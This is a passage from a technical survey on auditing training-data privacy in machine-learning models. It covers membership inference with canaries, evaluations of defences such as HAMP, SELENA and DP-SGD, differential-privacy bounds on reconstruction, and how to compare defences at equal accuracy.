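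Ordinary models show a milder version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They ran LiRA, a membership attack that compares a model's score on an image with the scores of other models trained with and without that image. When they pooled all the images, LiRA identified 4 percent of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. When they calculated both rates for each image separately, across all the models, LiRA identified the most exposed image 99.9 percent of the time.

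Few evaluators can train thousands of models for every defence. Pooling only the 500 most exposed images doesn't solve the problem, because exposure falls so steeply that their combined rate was 63 percent. Aerni and colleagues instead used canaries, which are records inserted into the training data to stand in for the most exposed ones. They gave 500 random images wrong labels and trained 64 models, with each canary present in half of them. This produces 64 × 500 = 32,000 guesses, of which 16,000 are about absent canaries. A false-positive rate of 0.1 percent therefore means 16 false alarms, which is enough to measure. The results for the canaries closely matched those for the single most exposed image.

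### Five defences and a tuned baseline

Aerni and colleagues used this method to test five defences, each tuned for privacy where it had suitable settings.

- HAMP trains the model to be less confident and randomises the confidence scores it outputs.
- RelaxLoss keeps the training loss from falling below a set level.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns each record's label from models that never saw that record.
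- Data-free distillation trains the final model only on synthetic images, labelled by a model that saw the private data.
- Self-supervised learning extracts features from unlabelled images and trains a simple classifier on them. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

They compared these with DP-SGD, which they tuned for accuracy using recent improvements to the method. None of the original evaluations of the five defences had included a DP-SGD model with more than 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

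| Defence | Standard attack, random images | Adapted test, canaries | Canaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | Mislabelled images | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | Mislabelled images | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | Mislabelled images with duplicates | 92.9% |
| SimCLR | 5.8% | 40.6% | Images from another dataset | 88.1% |
| MoCo | 2.0% | 65.0% | Images from another dataset | 88.4% |
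| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% | Mislabelled images | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | Strongest of three kinds | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | Strongest of three kinds | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 4.8% | 63.2% | Strongest of three kinds | 91.8% |

Data-free distillation looked the safest of the five defences in the standard test but was the second worst when tested with canaries. Some researchers had compared the synthetic images with the training data by eye and argued that such methods are private.

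Two defences needed a different attack. HAMP hides the model's real confidence, so the attack checked only whether the model classified 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image correctly. For self-supervised learning, the attack compared the features of altered copies of the same image, because these features are more alike if the image was in the training data. This raised the rate for MoCo on random images from 2.0 to 23.6 percent.

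The canaries also had to suit the defence. Self-supervised features don't depend on labels, so a wrong label exposes nothing, and Aerni and colleagues used unusual images instead. For SELENA, mislabelled images alone gave a rate of 13.8 percent. But when the training data included a near-duplicate, some of the models that labelled the duplicate had been trained on the mislabelled image and gave the duplicate the same wrong label. The duplicate was present only half the time, which limited the rate to about 50 percent. With the duplicate always present, the rate was 99.7 percent.

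At similar accuracy, HAMP leaked about ten times as much as the medium-accuracy DP-SGD model. The DP-SGD models used so little noise that their formal guarantees were worthless, with ε above 3,000 for medium accuracy and above 100 million for high accuracy. They were still the best defences in this test, except at very high accuracy, where SELENA was more accurate and leaked less. Aerni and colleagues suspect that no defence can protect the most exposed images at that accuracy, because a model may have to memorise rare images to classify similar ones correctly.

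The study used only CIFAR-10, and it tested DP-SGD against the standard attack because no better one was known for an attacker who sees only the final model. A better attack could narrow the gap. The experiments still show that a developer who proposes a defence without a guarantee should compare it with a well-tuned DP-SGD model.

### What carries over to reconstruction

An attacker who can recognise a training record may be unable to produce it, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out.

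*Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022) proves that any membership attack can be turned into a reconstruction attack, but the new attack's advantage over guessing is the membership attack's advantage divided by the number of possible records. If the unknown record is a four-digit PIN, a membership advantage of 0.5 becomes a reconstruction advantage of 0.5/10,000 = 0.00005. There are so many possible images that the advantage for an image is practically zero.

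An attacker with a very precise membership test can do better by testing every candidate. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, work out how precise the test must be. The attacker holds a list of N = n²/δ candidates, from which nature draws the n training records at random, and δ is a small permitted probability of failure. The attacker tests every candidate and returns those that the test accepts. If the test identifies a share q of the training records and its false-positive rate is around δ²/n², the expected number of false alarms is about

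N × δ²/n² = δ.

The attacker then recovers about qn records on average and, with high probability, returns no false ones.

With n = 100 training records and δ = 0.01, the list has a million candidates, and the false-positive rate has to be about one in 100 million. At that rate, a test that identifies half the training records would return about 50 true records and almost certainly no false ones. At the 0.1 percent rate Aerni and colleagues used, it would return about 1,000 false records along with the 50 true ones. A membership inference attack that looks very successful can therefore be of little use for reconstruction.

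Levi and Dagan also show that the attacker sometimes doesn't need a list. For one type of convex learning problem, they construct data that falls into categories, and the attacker computes a single candidate per category from the model's parameters. Every learner that is accurate on all data distributions then leaks a constant fraction of its training records on at least one distribution. However, in the proof the attacker can choose the distribution to suit the learner, and the number of values in each record must grow at least as fast as the eighth power of the number of training records. For ten training records, that is 100 million values per record, ignoring constant factors. Levi and Dagan say that the theorem doesn't show any particular model to be vulnerable.

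The reduction is most relevant where real attackers have short lists of candidates. Suppose an attacker knows a patient's whole row in a table except the date of birth. A century has about 36,500 dates, so a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent leaves about 37 wrong dates besides the right one. The evaluator must measure that rate on copies of the row with other dates, because a model that has memorised the row may also react to close variants. For approximate reconstruction, the attacker could test a grid of points instead of exact records. With ten values per field, three unknown fields give 1,000 candidates and ten give 10 billion.

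Resistance to membership inference doesn't prove that a model resists reconstruction either. The linear regression models described earlier resisted membership inference but not reconstruction from two versions of the model. *Let the Privacy Games Begin!* shows that resistance on average records doesn't imply resistance to reconstruction, because the standard definition of reconstruction gives the attacker every other training record. If the membership inference attacker also has those records, resistance does carry over, under certain conditions.

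Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2 to run LiRA at scale, and found no correlation between the success of membership inference and the extraction of training text. An evaluator therefore can't rely on membership scores to find the records that are easiest to reconstruct.

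The method of Aerni and colleagues applies to reconstruction. An evaluator inserts canaries into the training data, targets them with an adapted attack, and compares the results with those for canaries left out of training. Their percentages and ranking of defences cannot be applied to reconstruction until someone repeats the test with reconstruction attacks.

### Choosing canaries for reconstruction

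The best canary for membership inference may be a poor one for reconstruction. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, compared the two directly. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a language model, on emails from the company Enron, and inserted 3,000 canaries of each type, usually ten times each. Another 3,000 of the same type stayed out of training as controls. To test reconstruction, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and let it complete the next ten. They then computed

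lift = (inserted canaries completed within d edits) − (controls completed within d edits).

If the model completes 400 inserted canaries and 30 controls, the lift is 370. Subtracting the controls accounts for completions that the model could have predicted from ordinary language.

A version of the same model, trained to follow instructions, generated the canaries at various temperatures. Higher temperatures make unlikely words more frequent. The strangest canaries, generated at temperatures up to 3, worked best for membership inference. For reconstruction, canaries generated at 0.8 to 1.5 worked better than every older type, including random tokens and real emails. A very strange text leaves a clear trace in the model, but the model is unlikely to reproduce it word for word. The best temperature also rose with the number of parameters that fine-tuning could change, so evaluators have to choose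 canaries for each model.

A canary also needs a part that the attacker can't infer from the rest. Mitchell and colleagues excluded one older type of canary, a pair of tokens repeated 30 times, from the reconstruction test because anyone who sees the beginning can continue it.

*See through Gradients* (2021) reports that gradient inversion tends to work better on images with larger gradients. Picking the image with the largest gradient in each class produced a set of especially vulnerable images, so such images are good candidates for canaries. For other attacks, the mechanisms described in earlier sections suggest which records may be most exposed.

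| Attack | Canaries to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient inversion | Records with large gradients, or that activate neurons no other record in the batch does | Their contribution stands out from the rest of the batch |
| Model inversion | A class whose images share an unusual mark | The attack recovers what the images of a class have in common |
| Recovery from the weights | Records near the decision boundary, including mislabelled ones | These records contribute most to the weights |
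| Comparison of two versions | Records that the old model predicts badly | Deleting them changes the parameters most |
| Text completion | Plausible text with an unpredictable ending | The model can reproduce it but not guess it |

The defence can change which of these canaries works best. Pruning keeps the largest gradient entries, so a record whose gradient is concentrated in a few entries loses the least. If a defence adds noise only to records that looked exposed beforehand, the canaries should include records that its selection would miss. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues, 2024) describes such a defence, which uses LiRA to find vulnerable CIFAR-10 images and protects those during training. Some defences, such as SELENA, protect single records but not groups of similar ones, so the six hospitals should include invented patients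 with several X-rays each.

Inserting many similar canaries can make each one leak less. If the evaluator inserts hundreds of pictures of boats on land, the model learns that boats can be on land and no longer has to memorise any single picture. Random wrong labels avoid this because they follow no pattern that the model could learn. A canary inserted ten times, however, leaks more than a record that occurs once, so an evaluator who wants to know the risk to ordinary records should report results for canaries inserted once.

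The evaluator can choose among several types of canary by running a pilot with each and keeping the most exposed type. The final measurement needs new canaries and a new training run, because the type that did best in the pilot may have done so partly by chance.

### How many records and attempts

A test with no successful reconstruction is weak evidence if it is small. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5 percent when

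p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

If 50 attempts all fail, the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below about 6 percent. When no attempt succeeds, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

| Attempts without a success | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The attempts must be independent. Starting the same search 50 times on one gradient tests the search but doesn't count as testing 50 records. Canaries in the same training run share its random numbers, so the evaluator should spread them over several runs.

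Even then, the limit applies to the average record of the kind tested. In the example with 10 exposed records among 10,000, a random sample of 50 misses all ten about 95 percent of the time. The evaluator would need to sample about 2,600 records for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Gradient inversion can take thousands of steps per record, so testing that many often requires too much computation.

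Canaries need far fewer attempts because the evaluator chooses them to be exposed. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) illustrates the difference with a membership test that needs only one training run. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent on CIFAR-10, the test identified 5 percent of randomly chosen images, which is no better than guessing, so an evaluator using only random images would have found no leakage. The test identified 22 percent of mislabelled images and 31 percent of canaries designed for it.

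### Are canaries too unnatural?

Aerni and colleagues found that mislabelled canaries were about as exposed as the most exposed images in CIFAR-10 itself, which include people labelled "truck", a bird sitting on a car and an aeroplane without wings. Real datasets contain such errors and oddities, so the finding partly answers the objection that canaries exaggerate the danger because no customer's record looks like a mislabelled photograph or a text written at high temperature. Aerni and colleagues also found similar pairs with different labels in CIFAR-10, although SELENA's designers had considered mislabelled near-duplicates unlikely in practice.

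The objection is stronger for the other canaries. The comparison with 20,000 models covered only undefended models and mislabelled images. Nobody has shown that, under self-supervised learning, any natural CIFAR-10 image is as exposed as the images from another dataset were, so the 65 percent for MoCo may be too high for real data. Aerni and colleagues also concede that their 99.7 percent for SELENA isn't entirely realistic, because they found no natural pair in which both images were mislabelled.

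Mitchell and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using canaries that resemble real emails. They argue that such canaries may also be more reassuring to users who want to know whether data like theirs is safe. The canaries contain nothing private, so a developer can insert them into the real training run and inspect every leak. They replaced 6.4 percent of the training data in the main experiments, although a developer could use fewer.

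An evaluator can test the objection by attacking natural outliers alongside the canaries. The hospitals could look for X-rays that show a rare implant, have a wrong diagnosis or come from a child among adults, and report the results for these separately. If the canaries leak and the natural outliers do not, the defence may be adequate for the current patients. But the hospitals can't know what the next patient's X-ray will look like, so they would have to repeat the test as the data changes.

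## Bounding what any attack could recover

A test with canaries depends on the attack the evaluator ran, and a stronger attack may appear later. An upper bound covers every attack because it follows from the randomness in the defence. Such bounds exist mainly for defences that satisfy differential privacy. Pruning and label smoothing add no noise with a known distribution, so the usual derivations don't apply to them.

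### Reconstruction robustness

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, defined the quantity that most of these bounds limit. Their informed attacker knows the training algorithm, the released output and every training record except one, the target. A probability distribution called the prior describes what the attacker believes about the target beforehand. The evaluator chooses an error function ℓ and a threshold η, and the attack succeeds if its guess has an error of at most η. A training algorithm M is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every set D of known records and every attack R,

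Pr[ℓ(Z, R(M(D ∪ {Z}))) ≤ η] ≤ γ,

where Z is a random target from the prior. The comparison value is κ, the success probability of the best fixed guess:

κ = max over z₀ of Pr[ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η].

The number κ is the prior-only baseline. If only the four digits on a licence plate matter, ℓ can be 0 when all four are right and 1 otherwise. With all combinations equally likely, κ is 1/10,000, however many pixels the photograph has. Balle and colleagues regard the choice of ℓ and η as a policy question. The threshold η should correspond to the smallest leak that would seriously harm the person.

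A bound against the informed attacker also holds against anyone who knows less, provided the records are independent. If the training data contain five X-rays of one patient, a guarantee for each X-ray on its own does not cover the patient, so the developer has to protect all five together.

### From ε to a success rate

Pure differential privacy is the version without δ, the small allowance for outputs that break the guarantee. It means that replacing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε. To derive a bound on reconstruction, suppose first that the developer swaps the target for a fixed dummy record before training. The output then contains no information about the target, so any attack succeeds with probability at most κ. Now put the target back. For each possible target, some set of outputs leads the attack to a successful guess, and the probability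 of that set grows by at most a factor of e^ε. Averaging over the possible targets gives

γ ≤ κ · e^ε.

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981. If the attacker's best blind guess has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, no attack can succeed with probability above 0.000001 × 2,981, or about 0.3 percent. If the blind guess has a 0.1 chance, the bound is about 298, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds one.

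Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, derive a tighter limit for pure differential privacy:

γ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/κ).

The release multiplies the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. A prior of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, which can rise to about 331 to 1, a probability of 99.7 percent. The bound is now a valid probability, but it still guarantees practically no protection. For the prior of one in a million, the two formulas give almost exactly the same result.

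A low probability of reconstruction per person can still mean many reconstructions across a large dataset. The framework of Swanberg and colleagues also covers attacks on many people at once, if their records are independent. With 50,000 people, a limit of 0.3 percent each allows an average of about 149 successful reconstructions.

DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, which doesn't satisfy pure differential privacy. For Gaussian noise, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) is more convenient. Its parameter ρ converts to the usual guarantee through

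ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)),

so ρ = 1.05 gives ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001. For ρ below ln(1/κ), Balle and colleagues prove that

γ ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²).

With ρ = 1.05, the limit is about 0.07 percent for a prior of one in a million and 78 percent for a prior of 0.1. Both are lower than the limits for pure differential privacy at the same ε.

### What the attacker already knows about the target

The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of κ. Suppose the secret is a date of birth, one of 36,500 equally likely dates, and ε is 4. The bound is then about 0.15 percent. If the attacker already knows the year, only 365 dates remain, and the bound rises to 13 percent.

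Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy* that this problem occurs in practice. When they gave attackers information about the specific target, the measured success rates exceeded the published bounds. The theorems are still correct, but they cover an attacker who knows only about the general population. An evaluator can correct for this by computing κ from the distribution of targets who share the attributes the attacker knows.

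Guerra-Balboa and colleagues also object that reconstruction robustness counts successes that have nothing to do with the release. Sauer (2025), in *Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, gives the example of an attacker who infers that a patient has lung cancer because the patient smokes. The inference would work just as well if the patient's record had never been in the dataset. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues therefore propose the reconstruction advantage, which subtracts such successes, much like the earlier comparison with held-out records:

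Pr[success when the target is in the data] − Pr[success when another record takes its place].

Under pure differential privacy, an attacker's advantage can't exceed (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), whatever the attacker knows. This limit is 0.46 at ε = 1 but 0.999 at ε = 8, so at larger ε an evaluator needs a bound that accounts for what the attacker actually knows.

### Bounds from the settings of DP-SGD

A developer who knows the noise level and the number of steps can get a tighter bound than ε alone provides. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives such a bound for an informed attacker who also sees every noisy gradient.

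The calculation is simplest when every step uses the whole dataset. Let T be the number of steps and σ the noise multiplier, which is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the clipping limit. In the worst case, the attacker's evidence reduces to one number, which follows a standard normal distribution if the target is absent and the same distribution shifted by √T/σ if the target is present. With κ = 0.1, the attacker can pick an event that has a 10 percent chance when the target is absent, namely that the number exceeds 1.28. With one step and σ = 1, the shift is 1, and the chance of exceeding 1.28 rises to 38.9 percent when the target is present, which is the upper limit on any attack's success rate. After ten steps, the shift is 3.16 and the limit is 97 percent.

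In ordinary DP-SGD, each step includes each record only with probability q, so the attacker doesn't know which steps used the target. Hayes and colleagues estimate the bound for this case by simulation. They draw many outcomes of pure noise and compute how many times likelier each would be if the target were present. They keep the fraction κ of draws with the highest ratios, add up those ratios and divide by the total number of draws.

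In one test of how close an attack could come to the bound, the attacker had ten candidate images, one of which was the target. The attack computes the clipped gradient that each candidate would have produced at every step. It then subtracts the known records' contributions from the observed gradients and picks the candidate whose gradients best align with what remains. On CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with ε = 1, 10 and 100, this attack nearly reached the bound. The earlier bound of Balle and colleagues was useless at ε = 10 and 100 in the same test. The classifiers were 61.9, 89.1 and 91.3 percent accurate, compared with 93.9 percent without noise, but only their last layer was trained on the private images. The other layers were trained on public photographs.

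The list of candidates makes a great difference. Without it, Hayes and colleagues' best gradient-matching attack began to work on CIFAR-10 only at an ε between 1,000 and 10,000.

They also showed that the same ε can give different levels of protection. They varied q and adjusted the noise to keep ε at 4, with δ fixed at 0.00001 and the number of steps at 100.

| Share of records in each step (q) | Upper bound on success | Success of the attack |
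|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 20% | about 15% |
| 99% | about 35% | about 32% |

Blind guessing succeeds 10 percent of the time, so the attack did about 5 percentage points better than guessing in one configuration and 22 points better in the other. A single pair of ε and δ doesn't fully describe how the noise limits an attacker, and reconstruction can depend on the information it omits. Reports should therefore state q, σ and T as well as ε.

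### The dispute over informed attackers

*Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* (Ziller, Riess and colleagues, 2024; later retitled *From Mean to Extreme*) argues that an attacker who already has the target in a list of candidates would have no reason to reconstruct it. This objection is fair when the candidates are private photographs, but weaker for licence plates or birth dates, because anyone can list every possible value without knowing which is right.

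Cummings and colleagues propose a less informed attacker, who knows the population but none of the records. They prove that resisting this attacker is a strictly weaker requirement than reconstruction robustness. Ziller and colleagues assume an even less informed attacker, who knows the number of values in a record but nothing about their content.

Their attacker does control the model. The server sends out a "model" that multiplies each of the N input values by a weight and adds up the products, and uses the sum as the loss. The gradient of this loss is the input itself. With DP-SGD, the server receives

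βx + noise,

where β is the factor by which clipping shrinks the record x, and the noise in each value has standard deviation Cσ for a clipping limit C. For pixel values with a range of 1, Ziller and colleagues derive these limits on the average result:

- MSE ≥ C²σ²
- PSNR ≤ 10 log₁₀(1/(C²σ²))
- correlation ≤ 1/√(1 + Nσ²)

The correlation is 1 for a copy that differs only in brightness or contrast. If the attacker can average T noisy copies, the limit on the MSE falls by a factor of T. The table compares these limits with the bound for an informed attacker who must pick the target and has a prior of 0.1. The first row uses σ = 1, C = 1, N = 1,000 and one step, and each other row changes one setting.

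| Setting | Success in picking the target (at most) | MSE (at least) | PSNR (at most) | Correlation (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 38.9% | 1.0 | 0 dB | 3.2% |
| Ten steps | 97.0% | 0.1 | 10 dB | 10.0% |
| C = 0.01 | 38.9% | 0.0001 | 40 dB | 3.2% |
| N = 100,000 | 38.9% | 1.0 | 0 dB | 0.3% |

The second row shows that a gradient can be too noisy to reveal a recognisable picture but still let an attacker identify the right candidate almost every time. In the third row, the correlation limit shows that the attacker gets almost nothing, even though a PSNR of 40 decibels would normally mean a near-perfect copy. The PSNR limit is this high because it takes only the noise into account, while a smaller clipping limit shrinks the image along with the noise.

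The limits on MSE and PSNR apply only if the attacker uses the noisy gradient without further processing. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a plain grey image has an MSE of at most 0.25, well below the supposed minimum of 1.0 in the first row. An attacker with a good image generator could remove much more of the noise. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that their results can be too optimistic for this reason, and recommend always reporting them alongside worst-case bounds. An evaluator should therefore not present these figures, which describe one attack, as limits on every attack.

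### How much information an accurate copy requires

Two results from 2026 keep the informed attacker but replace the list of candidates with a broad distribution of possible records. Balle and colleagues had already shown that if the attacker knows very little about a record with d values, reconstruction is practically impossible even when ε is large, as long as ε grows more slowly than d. It was unclear whether reconstruction becomes possible when ε grows at least as fast as d.

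Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, answer this for linear regression. Their first theorem holds for any training algorithm that satisfies ρ-zCDP and for any attack, if the target x is independent of the other records. The attacker's guess x̂ satisfies

E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x‖² ≥ (1/(2πe)) · exp((2/d)(h − ρ)).

The left side is the relative error, which is 1 for a guess of all zeros. On the right, h is the differential entropy of the target after its values are rescaled to an average square of 1. Differential entropy measures how uncertain those values are. The proof uses the facts that the output contains at most ρ nats of information about the target (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and that an accurate copy of an uncertain record requires a minimum amount of information.

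If the d values are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, the right side simplifies to exp(−2ρ/d). The relative error is then at least 0.82 when ρ is a tenth of d, 0.14 when ρ equals d, and 0.002 when ρ is three times d. The bound therefore drops sharply when ρ is of the same order as d, but there is no exact value of ρ at which protection suddenly fails.

Another theorem shows that an attack works once ρ is much larger than d. The developer fits a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, then adds Gaussian noise to the weights. At the exact optimum, the gradients of all the records and the penalty sum to zero. The attacker therefore adds up everything except the target's gradient to get a vector parallel to the target record, much as in the earlier attack on deleted records. With the noise, the attack recovers the record up to sign and scale, and the relative error is at most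 a constant times d/ρ with high probability. The theorem assumes that the data has no extreme values and that the labels contain some random noise. To get this rate, the number of records must also be at least proportional to d, the penalty must be fairly strong, and the limit on each record's influence must be small.

Real images have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that if the attacker knows an s-dimensional space containing all the records, the transition moves from d to s. They tested this on CIFAR-10 images of frogs and trucks, using the s directions in which the images vary most. The error depended mainly on ρ/s. With s = 10, the error stopped falling because ten directions can't represent all the detail in an image.

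A developer therefore can't justify a large budget by counting pixels. A large error over the whole image also doesn't protect a small secret in it. A random four-digit number contains only ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2 nats. With ρ = 50, which converts to an ε of about 98 at δ = 0.00001, the theorem doesn't rule out an output that reveals all of a licence plate in a large photograph and little else. The impossibility result covers DP-SGD on any network, but the successful attack is proved only for linear regression, so a large ρ doesn't prove that a deep network leaks whole images.

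### Bounds on chosen features

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) lets the evaluator choose the features in which to bound the attack's error, which can be the pixels, one region of the image, or the internal features that LPIPS compares. Its reconstruction ratio is the attack's root-mean-square error in those features divided by the error from guessing the population average, which is the best guess without the release. A ratio of 1 means the attacker learned nothing useful.

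For m features with total variance V, the main theorem states that

ratio² ≥ (m/(2πeV)) · 2^(2(h − I)/m) − ms²/V,

or zero if the right side is negative. I is the information in bits that training reveals about the record. The entropy h, also in bits, measures how much the features vary across the population. Digital images have a finite number of possible values, so the analysis adds artificial noise with standard deviation s to the features to make h well defined, and the last term removes its effect. This noise plays no part in training.

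Before training, a developer can compute an upper limit on I from the noise multiplier σ and the sampling rate. When each of T steps uses all records, I is at most T/(2σ² ln 2) bits. For 100 steps with σ = 10, the limit is 0.72 bits. The evaluator estimates h from a sample of similar data, with a confidence margin.

The attacker in this theorem sees every intermediate model and knows the population and all other records. The records must be independent draws from the same population. The theorem does not cover attackers with extra information about the target, or preprocessing that uses the whole training set, such as subtracting the average image.

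On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the bound at ε = 16 was 0.513 for pixels and 0.588 for LPIPS features. Squaring 0.513 gives 0.26, so no attack can reduce the average MSE below 26 percent of the MSE from guessing the average face, an improvement of at most 5.8 decibels. The classifier was 96.1 percent accurate, one percentage point below the version without privacy. At ε = 8, the bound for pixels was between 0.68 and 0.75 on all four datasets tested.

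These are averages over the population, and Bourne and Allison found individual images that an attack recovered more accurately than the bound.

### Reading the gap between attack and bound

The true leakage lies between the success rate of the best known attack and the upper bound, if both assume the same attacker, prior and definition of success.

| Result | Possible explanations | What to do |
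|---|---|---|
| The attack nearly reaches the bound | Both are close to the true leakage | Accept the result for this attacker |
| The attack stays far below the bound | The attack is weak, the bound is loose, or the attack sees less than the bound assumes | Test a simplified system with a known optimal attack |
| The attack exceeds the bound | The noise is wrong, the prior omits something the attacker knows, the records are related, or chance | Check the code and assumptions, then repeat the test |

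Swanberg and colleagues show how to tell whether a gap between an attack's success and the bound comes from a weak attack or a loose bound. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD on 100 canaries, each with a secret from a list of ten tokens, and attacked the final model. They then computed the best possible attack on a simpler system that adds Gaussian noise directly to the secret. When all secrets were equally likely, the best possible attack almost reached the bound, so the bound was nearly tight. When secrets followed the uneven distribution of passwords or names, a gap remained, which shows that the bound could be tighter. At ε = 10, the attack on GPT-2 did much worse than the best possible attack on the simpler system. The GPT-2 attack saw only the final weights, while the bound also covers attackers who see every training step.

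Bourne and Allison traced their gap in a similar way. To handle large images, they split the features into small blocks and assumed that each block could receive all the leaked information. This assumption lowered the ratio by 0.10 to 0.33, while converting information to error lowered it by at most 0.03. Better mathematics could therefore raise the bound without any change to the defence.

### Choosing ε for reconstruction

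A developer can run the calculation backwards. For pure differential privacy, if κ is the prior and γ the highest success rate that the developer will accept, the largest permissible ε is

ε = ln[γ(1 − κ) / (κ(1 − γ))].

Swanberg and colleagues did this for language models with a slightly different criterion. They limited the advantage (γ − κ)/(1 − κ) to 0.05 for the most easily guessed secret of each type, with δ = 0.00001. This required an ε of at most 17.8 for random nine-digit numbers, 2.37 for names in emails, and 0.25 for nine-digit passwords that people chose themselves. Tests with random canaries alone would have suggested an ε far too large for common passwords.

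The six hospitals could list what an attacker might want from an X-ray and set a limit for each item. The priors and limits below are illustrative.

| Secret | Chance of a correct blind guess | Highest acceptable success rate | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient has pneumonia | 70% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Which of 50 known people the patient is | 2% | 5% | 0.94 |
| Date of birth printed on the image | 1 in 36,500 | 1% | 5.9 |
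| Random nine-digit patient number | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.1 |

The strictest row determines the budget. If ε = 0.25 makes the model useless, the hospitals have to decide openly whether to accept a higher risk that an attacker recovers the diagnosis. Removing printed text from the images would eliminate the last two rows but leave the first two unchanged. Because the hospitals use Gaussian noise, they should replace the last column with Hayes and colleagues' calculation, which gives the required noise directly.

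The budget also has to cover every release. If the hospitals publish two versions of the classifier, each trained from scratch with ε = 4, patients whose X-rays are in both training sets have a total ε of 8. For a secret with a prior of one in a million, the limit on an attack's probability of success rises from about 0.005 percent to 0.3 percent. A patient whose X-ray the hospitals delete before training the second version stays at ε = 4, even against an attacker who compares the two versions, because the second doesn't depend on her X-ray. If the hospitals instead use an unlearning algorithm that adjusts the old weights with the help of the deleted X-ray, this no longer holds, and the unlearning step needs its own guarantee.

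## Comparing defences at equal accuracy and reporting the result

A defence's strength means little unless we also know how much accuracy the model loses. Sending a gradient of zeros defeats every attack on it but contributes nothing to training, while sending the exact gradient preserves the model's accuracy but may expose every record. Most defences have a setting, such as the noise level or the share of entries pruned, that moves them between these extremes.

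In *Revisiting Gradient Pruning*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several defences. Its accuracy was 93.6 percent without a defence, 93.4 percent with 80 percent of each gradient pruned, and 76.0 percent with Gaussian noise. If the noisy version leaks less, noise may be the better defence, or the researchers may have used too much of it. Comparing only one setting of each defence can't distinguish these explanations.

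### Tracing leakage against accuracy

To compare defences at equal accuracy, the evaluator plots a curve of leakage against accuracy for each defence. They pick at least five settings, from no protection to the point where accuracy collapses. At each setting, they train the model several times with a suitable learning rate and record the average accuracy on test data. They then run every attack, adapted and tuned for that setting, and record the highest leakage. At a given accuracy, the defence with the lower curve is better.

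The curves of leakage against accuracy for two defences can cross, so the better choice can depend on the accuracy required. Suppose defence A leaks 5 percent of records at 90 percent accuracy and 4 percent at 85 percent accuracy, while defence B leaks 12 percent at 90 percent accuracy and 1 percent at 85 percent. A developer who needs 90 percent accuracy should choose A, and one who can accept 85 percent should choose B. If the required accuracy lies between two tested settings, the evaluator should train a model at that accuracy instead of interpolating linearly, because leakage can change abruptly.

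A defence's effect on performance also has to be measured in the same experiment as its leakage, because the same level of pruning can reduce performance by different amounts in different experiments. In *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025), accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 78.3 percent with half the entries pruned to 62.2 percent with 80 percent pruned. Xue and colleagues lost only 0.2 percentage points by pruning 80 percent. For a language model, Feng and colleagues report a score that fell from 0.72 with 75 percent pruned to 0.45 with 99 percent pruned, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

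Error feedback reduces the accuracy lost to pruning by having participants add the entries they removed to their next gradient before pruning again. For example, if an entry is 0.3 in two successive rounds and the participant prunes everything below 0.5, the participant sends 0 in the first round and 0.6 in the second. Xue and colleagues found that their own defence, dual gradient pruning, stayed close to the undefended accuracy with error feedback but did badly without it, sometimes failing to converge. However, the removed entries still reach the server in later rounds, mixed with those of other batches, so an attack on a single round may understate the leakage.

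### Error bounds for two-layer networks

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, compared defences by their cost and by the strongest of several attacks. They also derived error bounds for networks with two layers,

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aₘφ(wₘ·x),

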